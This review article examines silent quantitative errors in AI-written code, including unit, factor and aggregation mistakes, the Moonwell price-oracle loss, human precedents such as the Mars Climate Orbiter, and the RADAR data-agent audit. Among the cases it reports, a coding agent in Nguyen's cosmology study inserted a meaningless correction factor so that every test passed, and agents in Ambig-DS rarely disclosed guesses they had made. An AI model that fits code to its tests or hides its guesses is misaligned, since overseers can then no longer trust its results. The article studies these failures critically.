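# Silent quantitative errors in AI-generated code for finance, medicine and engineering

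## What makes a numerical error silent

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write programs that calculate drug doses, value portfolios and simulate chemical reactors. A silent quantitative error occurs when such a program runs to the end without an error message or warning but returns a believable number that is wrong. A program can also fail visibly, by crashing, raising an exception (the programming language's signal that an operation went wrong) or not producing an expected file.

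People can notice a crash without knowing the right answer, so loud errors are easy to find and count. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) covers 86,726 errors in code from seven language models, more than any earlier analysis. All of them are compilation or runtime errors, so the count excludes programs that compiled, ran and printed the wrong total.

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example of a silent error. An agent (a language model that runs code, reads the results and revises its work over several steps) was asked to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged the two tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every row of one with every row of the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows, 20 of them mismatched. Most of the failed runs in the paper's audit also failed silently.

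### Why the code runs anyway

A stored number does not include its unit. Five milligrams and five micrograms of a drug are both 5 in memory, and a program that adds them returns 10. The time period is also missing. An interest rate of 0.05 may be per year or per month, and 5% a month compounds to about 80% a year. The number also doesn't show which population it describes, so a default rate of 0.12 may refer to all borrowers or only to those whose loans have come due.

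*SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces unit errors in drone firmware to the types that programmers declare, such as int and double, which specify how the machine stores a value but not what it measures. In one case, from the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, a function estimates the vertical distance between the drone and an obstacle after a given time. Positions are in centimetres and speeds in metres per second, but the function subtracts speed times time from distance before dividing by 100 to convert to metres. For example, an obstacle 10 metres away and closing at 5 metres per second should be 5 metres away after one second, but the function computes (1000 − 5) / 100 and returns 9.95. Some checkers that track physical dimensions would pass this line, because metres and centimetres are both units of length.

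Some libraries attach a unit to every variable, but someone has to annotate the whole program first, and according to Taylor and colleagues, popular open-source drone firmware doesn't use them. Without such a library, programmers have to rely on the documentation to find a variable's unit. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) describes an attempt to add units to parts of a mature, widely used weather model, in which researchers had to consult textbooks and papers for information missing from the documentation.

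Programmers also turn loud errors into silent ones when they choose code that substitutes a default for a missing value. MedCalc-Bench tests language models on medical calculations by comparing their answers with reference values from its own calculator code. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of that code, reports over 20 faults, including a lookup key misspelled as `liver_diease`. In Python, `record["liver_diease"]` stops the program if the record has no such key. The equally common `record.get("liver_diease", 0)` returns 0 instead, so the program treats a patient with cirrhosis as having a healthy liver.

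### Kinds of error

The examples below are invented. Every line in the "wrong" column runs.

| Kind | Sector | Wrong | Right | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Medicine | `dose_mg = 5 * weight_lb` | `5 * weight_lb / 2.2046` | Dose 2.2 times too high |
| Factor | Finance | `value_usd = value_eur` | `value_eur * usd_per_eur` | Off by the exchange rate |
| Aggregation | Finance | `mean(branch_default_rates)` | `sum(defaults) / sum(loans)` | A tiny branch weighs as much as a huge one |
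| Boundary or filter | Medicine | `age > 65` | `age >= 65` | Drops everyone aged exactly 65 |
| Coefficient or formula version | Engineering | `I = b * h**3 / 3` | `b * h**3 / 12` | Beam looks four times too stiff |
| Sign | Engineering | `net = weight + uplift` | `weight - uplift` | Wind seems to hold the roof down |

These kinds of error overlap. A unit error is usually also a factor error, because it makes the result wrong by a constant multiplier, though the ArduPilot function is an exception. A missing multiplication by an exchange rate is the plainest factor error, and it caused the price error at the crypto lending platform Moonwell.

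*From Scores to Steps* (2025) separates three causes of unit errors in medical calculation: a missing conversion, an incorrect conversion, and a misread label. Its example of a missing conversion is a creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) of 134 µmol/L, entered directly into a formula that expects mg/dL. The correct input is about 1.5, so the number entered is 88 times too large, and a clinician would probably question the result. Converting in the wrong direction causes a larger error than not converting, because multiplying by a factor c where the formula needs division makes the value wrong by c squared instead of c. The MedCalc-Bench audit found this reversal in the code for HOMA-IR, an index of insulin resistance. In engineering, the errors checked for in *Text2Model* (2025), a study of chemical reactor models written by language models, include mixing joules and calories in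 the same equation.

Wrong coefficients are harder to spot, since 0.7 looks as plausible as 0.9. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation, which estimates kidney function, divides creatinine by 0.7 for women and by 0.9 for men. The audited code used 0.7 for men, which, with the equation's exponent of −1.2, makes the estimate 26% too low for every man with a creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL. The same code converted fentanyl patches to their morphine equivalent with a factor of 0.13 instead of the 2.4 in the 2022 table from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It therefore converts a patch of 50 micrograms per hour to 6.5 mg of morphine a day instead of 120 mg.

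Both of those faults were in a benchmark's reference code. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reports one in an AI-generated tool. The tool searched a text for drug names and matched "cortisone" inside "hydrocortisone". It then applied the conversion for cortisone, the weaker drug, and returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone, which would pass for an ordinary dose as easily as the reference answer of 6.029 mg.

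AI-generated code tends to omit filters when the rule behind them was never stated explicitly. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent rewriting parts of an old system kept the rules that the old code enforced as explicit checks but dropped query conditions such as `IdCor > 0`, so the new code could return rows that the old query excluded.

A result can have the wrong sign even when the arithmetic is correct. *Linear Algebra with Disordered Sparse Matrices that have Spatial Structure* describes how the physicists Hayakawa and Kinoshita relied on the algebra program FORM, which returned +24 where they expected −24. The program followed a Dutch convention for the Levi-Civita tensor, and the physicists had assumed a different one.

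Floating-point rounding differs from the errors above. Computers store most fractions approximately, so `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004. The discrepancy is usually harmless, but it can grow into a silent error. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026) describes the classic cause, cancellation, which happens when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. For example, `(1 + 1e-15) - 1` comes out 11% too high. The formula is right in such cases, so calculating with more digits fixes the result, but it would not fix a dose calculated from a weight in pounds instead of kilograms.

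### Where a language model has to guess

Software teams used to move from requirements to design to code, and at each step someone could ask what a vague phrase meant. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) points out that a language model goes from request to running code in one step and settles the open questions along the way. Wu calls an assumption implicit if the request does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the request but change what the code does on some input.

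If a prompt requests a dose at 5 mg per kg and the data has a column named `weight`, the code could multiply the column by 5, which assumes kilograms, or divide it by 2.2 first, which assumes pounds. Both versions satisfy the request. In Wu's example, the prompt asked for two numbers that add up to a target, but GPT-4o wrote a function that returns their positions in the list. Positions are also numbers, so nothing in the output shows that they are the wrong ones.

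Wu counted 676 implicit assumptions in 180 generated programs, an average of 3.8 per program. Most concern input checks, error handling, return formats or speed, and none of the six categories covers units or statistical definitions. The count shows that models routinely fill gaps, but not how often they guess a quantity.

Business questions also leave scope and definitions open. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, consider a request for the region with the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. The code can still return a region if it totals the revenue instead of averaging it, keeps the trial accounts, groups by sales office, uses the calendar quarter when the company means the fiscal one, or matches customers by name. The first two errors contradict the request, but "last quarter" is ambiguous, and "active" probably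 is too. In their clinical example, the code selects patients by date of visit when the analysis needs the date of diagnosis.

Models often meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) omitted known requirements from prompts for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met the missing requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances. The percentages won't carry over, because the models are old and the tasks were prose, such as travel advice. The weakness on conditional requirements still matters because many dosing and tax rules are conditional.

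A guess does less harm if the model mentions it. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, built 51 prediction tasks in which the data held two plausible target columns, such as `val_1` and `val_2`, and the prompt said only to predict the value. In spring 2026 they ran Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 as agents. The agents submitted predictions for the wrong column on 39% to 63% of tasks, about what random guessing would produce, and the prompt gave them no basis for doing better. They could have disclosed the guess, but their final answers flagged the choice at most 4% of the time. When agents could ask one question before starting, Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the intended column on 96% of tasks, up from 55%, and GPT-5.4 on 71%, up from 27%. The agents clearly lacked information rather than skill, although the set-up is artificial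 because real columns seldom have such bare names.

### The oracle problem

Testing a program requires knowing what it should return. Software engineers call an independent source of that knowledge an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect as the bottleneck in automated testing. The problem is severe for numerical code because people write a program to value a portfolio or simulate a reactor when they do not yet have the answer. In *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a systematic review, 30% of the primary studies list this problem as a challenge. Scientists make do with substitutes such as simplified data, cases with an exact mathematical solution, experimental measurements and professional judgement.

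Barr and colleagues treat a crash as an implicit oracle, which works on nearly any program and requires no knowledge of the subject. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Checking only that a program did not crash is close to complete but far from sound.

A written answer key helps, but keys have errors too. The reference dose of 6.029 mg in the hydrocortisone case looks slightly wrong. By the usual equivalence, 20 mg of hydrocortisone matches 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, a ratio of 0.0375, which gives 6.11 mg. Rounding the ratio to 0.037 first gives 6.029 mg. The MedCalc-Bench audit lists intermediate rounding in steroid conversion among the faults it fixed. It also made a debatable fix to CURB-65, a pneumonia score, by raising the urea nitrogen threshold from above 19 to above 20 mg/dL. The usual limit is 7 mmol/L,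 or about 19.6 mg/dL, so a reading of exactly 20 mg/dL should score a point but doesn't under the revised test.

An answer can match a correct answer key even when the computation behind it is wrong. Dutta and Moharir gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 database questions with a plain prompt, and it answered 20 correctly. Eleven of those 20 answers came from queries that failed a check of the computation itself. A query that omits a necessary filter, for example, still returns the right answer if the data happen to contain no rows that the filter would remove.

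### What a range check lets through

The simplest partial oracle is a range check, which rejects any number outside the span of legitimate values. It is complete if the span is wide enough. How unsound it is depends on the size of the error relative to the span, which a small calculation can illustrate, though not measure.

Suppose legitimate values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over D powers of ten. An error that multiplies a value by k moves it up that scale by log10(k), so the result stays in range unless the value started within log10(k) of the top. The share of these errors that a range check misses is therefore 1 − log10(k)/D, or zero where that is negative. The share is the same for errors that divide by k, because only values within log10(k) of the bottom leave the range.

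| Error | k | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of a total counted twice | 1.05 | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong CKD-EPI constant for men | 1.35 | 87% | 93% | 97% |
| Pounds taken as kilograms | 2.2 | 66% | 83% | 91% |
| Tenfold error | 10 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Thousandfold error | 1000 | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Narrowing the range catches many more large errors but hardly any more small ones. A single range for all drugs, from micrograms to grams, has a D of about 6 and would miss half of all thousandfold errors, such as those caused by confusing milligrams with micrograms. A separate range for each drug, one power of ten wide, would catch all thousandfold errors.

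Real values cluster in the middle of their range, so small errors are more likely to go undetected than the formula suggests, and large ones are more likely to be caught. For example, a check that accepts adult body weights from 40 to 200 kg also accepts a weight entered in pounds for anyone who weighs between 40 and 90 kg.

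## Incident reports: wrong numbers that reached use

In the best-documented case, AI-assisted code put a wrong number into use at Moonwell, a lending platform that runs as a set of programs on public blockchains. Customers deposit one crypto asset as collateral and borrow another against it. The platform calculates how much each customer may borrow from the dollar price of every asset, which it reads from feeds of market prices called price oracles. On 15 February 2026, one of these feeds started reporting $1.12 for a token that was trading at about $2,200.

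### Moonwell's missing multiplication

The token, cbETH, represents ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) that its owner has locked up to earn rewards. The rewards accumulate inside the token, so one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. Its dollar price is that ratio multiplied by the dollar price of ether:

1.12 ether per cbETH × about $1,964 per ether ≈ $2,200 per cbETH

The new configuration sent the platform only the first number, 1.12, without multiplying it by the dollar price of ether. This was a unit error as well as a factor error, because 1.12 was correct as an amount of ether but the platform read it as dollars. The result was almost 2,000 times too low.

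Rekt's *Moonwell*, a pseudonymous article from February 2026, gives the fullest account of what followed. At 6:01 pm UTC the platform made a routine switch, approved by its token holders, to new price-feed contracts from the data supplier Chainlink. Automated trading programs reacted within the same block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain processes together.

These programs make money from liquidations. When a borrower's collateral no longer covers the loan, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral of the same value, plus a small bonus. Suppose a customer had deposited one cbETH and borrowed $1,000. After the switch, the platform valued that collateral at $1.12. A bot could repay about a dollar of the loan and take a token worth $2,200. The customer lost the token, and the remaining $999 of the loan had no collateral. Bots took 1,096 cbETH this way, worth about $2.4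 million at the market price and about $1,230 at the reported price.

A smaller group of users instead deposited a little collateral, borrowed cbETH as if each token cost $1.12, and kept it. Moonwell ended up with $1,779,045 of bad debt (loans that no longer had enough collateral behind them) across eleven assets. Loans of cbETH made up the largest part, $1.03 million, and probably went mostly to this smaller group, since people who deposit cbETH usually want to borrow something else.

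Anthias Labs, the firm that managed Moonwell's risk settings, noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the limit on cbETH borrowing to 0.01. That blocked new loans but didn't protect customers who already had cbETH as collateral. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, any correction to a price feed had to go through five days of voting and waiting. The delay exists to stop anyone from slipping in a harmful change, but in this case it kept one in place while liquidations continued at the wrong price.

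One of the project's tests asserted that the reported price was greater than zero, so 1.12 passed. The price was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, and a test that it was within a factor of ten of the market price would have caught the error. Checking an invariant would also have worked. One cbETH represents more than one ether, so its dollar price should not be far below ether's, and comparing the two needs no outside source for the price of cbETH. According to Protos, Mikko Ohtamaa of the trading firm Trading Strategy argued that an automated test suite normally catches this kind of mistake whoever wrote the code, but that no test here checked whether the price was plausible.

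### Who left it out

The faulty configuration entered Moonwell's code through pull request 578, a set of edits that one contributor submitted for review. A line in the record of the edits, "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6", named an Anthropic model as co-author. ForkLog reported that Pashov, an auditor of blockchain programs, pointed to that line and linked the loss to vibe coding, which means letting an AI system write code without reading it closely. Pashov later softened the criticism, granting that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, and faulted the project for its weak testing, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

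The co-author line shows that Claude worked on the change, but not who left out the multiplication. Rekt lists Claude's contributions as a fix to the validation of a number type, handling for two configurations that share a feed, the removal of an unused import, and the test that the price is above zero. None of these is the price calculation, so the list doesn't support the article's conclusion that the AI made the error. It does support the claim that Claude edited code around the fault, added a test too weak to detect it, and did not point it out.

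GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool, also missed the error. It reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, none about the price. Human reviewers approved the change, and 99.1% of the votes cast were in favor. Ohtamaa later gave the same pull request to Claude and asked which price-feed address was wrong and why. Because the prompt already revealed that there was a fault and roughly where it was, the trial doesn't show whether the same model would have found it in an ordinary review.

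Moonwell's earlier losses give some support to Pashov's second opinion. In October 2025, during a market crash, a gap between Chainlink's prices and those on trading venues left Moonwell with $1.7 million of bad debt. In November a feed overvalued another token, wrsETH, so badly that an attacker could borrow real assets against a tiny deposit of it. In *Explained*, an analysis for the security firm Halborn, Behnke (2025) puts the attacker's profit at about $1 million and the remaining bad debt at $3.7 million, twice the February figure. Nobody has reported that AI-written code played a part in either case.

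The November error had a different cause. The number from Chainlink was already wrong, and Moonwell's code used it as designed. In February, the incoming ratio was right but the calculation was incomplete. Testing the calculation would have caught only the February error, while rejecting implausible prices at runtime would have stopped both. Behnke recommended such guardrails three months before the February failure.

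Published accounts of the November failure also disagree on its size. Rekt gives the reported price as 1,649,934 ether per token, and Behnke gives it as about $5.8 million, with ether just under $3,500. At $3,500 per ether, Rekt's figure equals about $5.8 billion, a thousand times Behnke's, so at least one of the two is wrong.

A range check would have helped much less at Aave, a larger lending platform. In March 2026, Aave valued the token wstETH 2.85% too low and liquidated about $26 million of positions, according to *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* (Miller, 2026). The cause was a mismatch between a stored exchange ratio and its timestamp, inside a safeguard that caps how fast a price may rise. An error of 2.85% would pass almost any check on plausible prices, but it was enough to hurt customers who had borrowed close to their limit. Miller mentions no AI involvement.

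### Other cases with an AI in them

Few other public cases resemble Moonwell's, and the closest comes from astrophysics. Paul Sutter had used an AI system extensively to rewrite a program that searches maps of galaxies for voids, the large empty regions between them. In February 2026, he presented the new version, which was ten times faster than the old one, to a room of collaborators. Tangermann (2026) reports in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* that ten minutes in, one of them said something looked off. The program was mishandling the edges of the surveys, and everything calculated after that step was wrong too.

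Such a fault could easily arise at the edge of a survey, which covers only part of the sky. The region just outside contains no galaxies in the data, and the program has to distinguish missing data from empty space. Sutter admitted the error voluntarily, which makes the AI's involvement credible, but did not name the model or give the size of the error. Sutter also describes the AI as a partner in the rewrite, so the edge handling may have been partly Sutter's own. A colleague caught the fault because the results did not look as they should.

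A second case from cosmology has clearer authorship but never became an incident. Nguyen (2026), in *Can an AI physicist write correct code without understanding the physics?*, supervised Claude-based coding agents over 57 sessions as they built a module that calculates how matter clusters in the universe. The agents fixed most bugs without help, but one inserted a correction factor with no physical meaning that made every test pass, so the test results showed no sign of the error. The Moonwell tests were too weak to detect the error, whereas here the agent had fitted the code to the tests, so adding more tests of the same kind might only have produced a better fit.

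Some reported AI errors involve wrong numbers but not wrong code. In 2025 an engineer at the US Department of Government Efficiency built a tool that used language models to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. ProPublica obtained the code and prompts and found that the model had valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000, an error of almost 1,000 times. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, includes the case, but the error came from the model's reading of documents, and correct code around the model would have passed on the same figures.

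The output would have been easy to check. Counting repeated values would have shown that 1,100 different contracts had the same value. Those contracts would also have added up to more than $37 billion, a total that someone could have compared with the department's accounts.

Attributing a failure to AI is hard even when the failure is obvious and the company keeps detailed records. Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour breakdown of checkout and product pricing. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was prepared. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It said that in one incident an engineer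 had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, but it still called the cause unrelated to AI. Both accounts may describe the same events, since a change an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice can be AI-assisted without being AI-written.

| Case | What the AI did | Evidence of its role | Wrong number in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonwell, 2026 | Edited code in the faulty change | Co-author line in the code's history | Yes, for days |
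| Sutter's void finder, 2026 | Helped rewrite the program | Sutter's own account | Presented to colleagues, size unknown |
| Nguyen's cosmology module, 2026 | Wrote a meaningless correction factor | Supervised sessions | No |
| Veterans Affairs contracts, 2025 | Misread contract values | Code and prompts | Yes, but not from AI-written code |
| Amazon outages, 2026 | Disputed | Leaked documents against a company statement | No, the failures were loud |

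Of these, only the Moonwell incident has a known wrong number, a measured loss and a record of AI involvement in the change, and even there it is unclear whether AI or a person wrote the faulty step.

Incident databases don't resolve the uncertainty. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* is an entry in a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news, so a count of such entries reflects how the press described each case. The headline attributes the loss to AI-generated code, but according to the explanation below it, which is marked as AI-generated, a human developer could have made the flaw, and the event counts as an AI incident because AI assistance "played a role".

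### The same errors, made by people

People made errors with the same structure long before language models wrote code. Several of the older cases, unlike the AI cases, had an inquiry that traced the wrong number to a single step.

| Case | Faulty step | Size of the error | Hidden for | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan risk model, 2012 | Divided by a sum instead of an average | Half the correct value | Over three months | A review after the bank had dropped the model |
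| Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010 | Averaged 15 of 20 rows | 0.3 percentage points | Three years | A student's failed replication |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Read pound-force seconds as newton-seconds | 4.45 times too low | Over nine months | Loss of the spacecraft |
| Sleipner A platform, 1991 | Modelled a joint too coarsely | 47% too low | From design to the ballast test | The platform sank |
| UCSF antibiotic order, 2013 | Typed mg into a field for mg/kg | 38.5 times too high | Less than a day | The patient's symptoms |
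| Omnipod 5 app, 2023 | Dropped a leading decimal point | 10 or 100 times too high | Under two years | The manufacturer's recall |

JPMorgan's error was in a spreadsheet that estimated value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a few days in a hundred. The bank's management task force described the error in January 2013. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet subtracted the old rate from the new one, then divided the difference by the sum of the two rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, dividing by the average of 2.5% gives a relative change of 40%, but dividing by the sum of 5% gives 20%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every movement and understated the portfolio's volatility.

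That fault was hard to notice because people expected the new model to produce a lower risk figure. The trading unit believed the old model overstated its risk. Reverting to the old model in May 2012 raised the unit's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. That gap can't be attributed entirely to the division error, since the models also differed in other ways. The unit's traders chose the positions, which went on to lose about $6 billion, but the spreadsheet error understated the risk figure meant to limit those positions.

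The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that the economies of countries with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, couldn't reproduce this figure from public data and asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet. The formula for the average stopped five rows early, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The spreadsheet showed no error because a formula that leaves out rows is still valid.

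In 2013 Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin put the correct average at 2.2%. The rows missing from the spreadsheet account for only 0.3 points of the 2.3-point gap, though commentators often blame them for all of it. The rest comes from excluding some early post-war years and from weighting countries equally, so that a single bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet mistake and defended the other two choices. Some aggregation errors are slips, but others are disagreements about what the average should mean, which no test of the code can settle.

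Mars Climate Orbiter is the standard example of a unit error. The spacecraft fired small thrusters to control its rotation, and each firing also nudged its path. A ground program wrote the size of each push to a file in pound-force seconds. The program that read the file treated the numbers as newton-seconds, the unit the written specification required. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. NASA's investigation board calculated that the orbiter came within 57 km of the Martian surface instead of the planned 226 km. The lowest altitude it could have survived was about 80 km.

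The software did not flag the error, but there were signs of it elsewhere. Obvious formatting faults made the files unusable for the first four months of the flight. Engineers fixed the format in April 1999 and noticed within about a week that the data looked anomalous. Navigators also noticed discrepancies, but nobody traced them to their source. Investigators identified the factor of 4.45 six days after the spacecraft was lost. A program that tracks units might have found the error earlier, but only if the file stated its units.

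Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform, was to stand on a base of hollow concrete cells. Its designers calculated the forces in the walls with finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small blocks and solves equations for each one. Where the cells met, the blocks were too large and badly shaped, so the program calculated a shear force (the force that makes one part of a wall slide past another) that was 47% too low. In August 1991, while engineers were lowering the base into a fjord to test it, a wall gave way and the structure sank. Investigators from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF also found that the steel reinforcement was poorly anchored. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which the wall broke.

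That program's formulas were correct, but the designers had used an approximation that was too rough for that part of the structure, and the program returned an ordinary-looking number. The same thing still happens on a smaller scale. Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS) is a British scheme to which engineers voluntarily report safety concerns. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS* describes a slab whose computer model underestimated how far it would bend and how much steel it needed. The builders put in less than half the required reinforcement, and the slab cracked. Nobody had checked the model with a basic hand calculation.

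Errors can also come from software that many firms share. The Institution of Civil Engineers describes a building control officer who noticed in 2016 that designs submitted for approval kept containing the same calculation error, which was traced to a flaw in the design software. In April 2026, CROSS (2026) published a report from a user who had found wrong properties for a steel section in structural analysis software. Comparing two designs from the same program would not have revealed either error, because both designs would contain it. The 2016 flaw predates AI coding assistants. The 2026 report does not mention an AI system, so it is unclear who or what entered the wrong properties.

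Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, reconstructed the antibiotic overdose in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The 16-year-old patient weighed 38.6 kg and needed 5 mg per kg, or 193 mg. The nearest tablet contained 160 mg, so a pharmacist asked the doctor to re-enter the order to match it. The doctor typed 160. But for patients under 40 kg, the ordering system treated the number as a dose per kilogram, so it calculated 160 × 38.6 = 6,176 mg, and the order became 38½ tablets instead of one. The patient took all of them, had a seizure, and survived.

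As with Moonwell, the error came from a single multiplication. Moonwell's program left out one that the result needed, which made the result wrong by a factor equal to the price of ether. Here, the system multiplied the dose by the patient's weight when the doctor did not want it to, so the dose was too large by that factor. The overdose was not completely silent, because the system showed alerts. The doctor and the pharmacist dismissed them, as staff did with many others every day, which shows that a range check can work and still not prevent harm.

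The Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump that patients can control from a phone. In December 2023 its manufacturer, Insulet, issued a correction for the Android app because the dose calculator ignored a decimal point if it was the first character a user typed when changing a dose. An entry of .5 units became 5, ten times too much, and .05 also became 5, a hundred times too much. Many adults take 5 units with a meal, so the number looked normal. A fixed limit for all patients would not have caught the error, but a comparison with the patient's own usual doses might have. Medication-safety guidelines already advise writing 0.5, never .5, because people also overlook a decimal point with no digit before it.

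### What the cases cannot show

None of these reports gives a rate. Moonwell is one faulty configuration among an unknown number that AI systems helped to write, most of which may be fine. The number of public cases is a product of several unknowns:

public cases = programs in use × share with an error × share found × share published

The number of public cases alone can't establish an error rate, because very different rates can produce the same number. In a hypothetical example, one public case could come from a million programs, 1% of which contain an error, if people found 1% of the errors and published 1% of those. It could also come from ten thousand programs, 0.01% of which contain an error, if people found and published every error. Audits of spreadsheets and hospital orders avoid this problem by examining every item in a sample, and experiments avoid it by setting the number of tasks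 in advance.

An incident report that doesn't mention AI, like those on Aave and the steel section, is weak evidence that people wrote the code. The Moonwell case has evidence of AI involvement because some coding tools add a co-author line to the code's history. Users can turn this feature off, and code copied from a chat window never has such a line.

A report that does mention AI says little about cause either, now that AI-written code is everywhere. Cawley (2026), in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, makes that plain in the title. If AI systems write a share s of all code, and their code goes wrong r times as often as human code, then the share of errors in AI-written code is

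s × r / (s × r + 1 − s)

If AI writes 80% of code (s = 80%) and its code has the same error rate as human code (r = 1), AI-written code contains 80% of the errors. At half the human error rate (r = 1/2), AI-written code still contains two thirds of them. The list of AI incidents could therefore grow even if AI systems make fewer mistakes than people do. Estimating r requires knowing who wrote the code that worked, which incident reports never include.

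Surveys rely on the same uncertain attributions, and they tend to ask about visible failures. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report in which four in five organisations said they had suffered outages because of AI code. Outages are easy to notice, but the same organisations could have wrong totals in their accounts without knowing it.

The largest gap in these reports is the errors that nobody has found. Each error in this section came to light because bots profited from a wrong price, a wall broke, a patient fell ill, or a colleague knew what the result should look like. Aave's 2.85% error was noticed because it triggered automatic sales. The same error in a quarterly valuation that triggers nothing could go unnoticed for years. Reinhart and Rogoff's missing rows went unnoticed for three years in one of the most widely discussed economics papers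 of its time, and were found only because a student asked for the file. Published cases therefore tend to be large errors with quick, visible consequences, and probably don't represent the typical error well.

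## Experiments on data analysis and financial spreadsheets

Suppose a shop has three orders, worth $100, $200 and $300, and a separate table of shipments. The $200 order went out in two parcels, so its number appears twice in the shipments table. If someone asks for the total value of shipped orders, an AI system could write this query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

`SELECT SUM(orders.amount) FROM orders JOIN shipments ON orders.id = shipments.order_id`

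A join pairs each row of one table with every row of the other that has the same key, here the order number. The $200 order matches two shipments, so the joined table has four rows and the total is $800 instead of $600. The database gives no warning because a key can legitimately occur more than once.

Some obvious checks miss this aggregation error. The average of the four rows is $200, which is also the correct average of the three orders. Changing the sum to `SUM(DISTINCT orders.amount)` gives $600, but only because no two orders cost the same. If the shop had two separate $200 orders, that version would count only one of them. Comparing row counts before and after the join is more reliable, since three orders went in and four rows came out.

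A rate can be wrong even when every row appears exactly once. If one bank branch has 1 default in 10 loans (10%) and another has 20 in 1,000 (2%), the average of the two rates is 6%, but only 21 of the 1,010 loans defaulted, or 2.1%. The 6% is a correct average of the branch rates, so it is an error only if the user wanted the default rate across all loans.

Researchers can count errors like these in experiments, because they have the right answer to every task beforehand.

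### An audit of 580 failed runs

The mismatched top-five rankings described earlier come from an audit by Yan and colleagues. They ran DS-STAR, an agent that writes data-analysis code and repeatedly checks its plan against the results, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. KramaBench has 104 questions whose answers are spread across files from fields such as astronomy and law. DA-Code has 500 tasks in data cleaning, machine learning and exploratory analysis, and DABStep has 450 questions about financial data.

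DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those runs (69.8%), it returned a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem. It delivered nothing on 84 tasks, and 41.8% of the 970 results it did deliver were silently wrong. The audit leaves out runs that earned partial credit, some of which may also contain wrong numbers. It also counts some errors that aren't numerical, such as output in the wrong form.

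Yan and colleagues sorted the silent errors into five categories: wrong scope or selection (for example, the wrong rows or period), wrong transformation (such as a bad join), wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data. They then built RADAR, software that runs an agent's steps and checks them against the data. The agent has to submit each step as one of eight types of operation and name the tables it uses, so RADAR can look up the information it already has about those tables.

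One of RADAR's checks blocks an agent from joining two tables of several rows each without specifying how to match their rows. It prompts the agent for a key or for confirmation that every combination of rows is intended. On the task with the two rankings, this check led the agent to pair the entries by rank.

Another check catches filters for values that don't exist. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", a filter for "United States" matches nothing, so RADAR rejects it and returns the actual values. RADAR runs this check only when it has a complete list of the column's values, because a preview of the first few rows might omit a valid value. It compares the number of distinct values in its list with the number in the column, and skips the check if they differ or if the column has too many values to list.

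Neither check would prevent the $800 total, because that join has a valid key. RADAR records how many rows each step returns, but the agent would have to notice that four rows is too many.

With RADAR, silent errors fell from 405 to 289, and runs that delivered nothing fell from 84 to 24. Most of the reduction in silent errors came from transformation errors, which dropped from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, or about 80 fewer errors. Scope errors fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%, or about 10 fewer, and made up more than half of the remaining silent errors.

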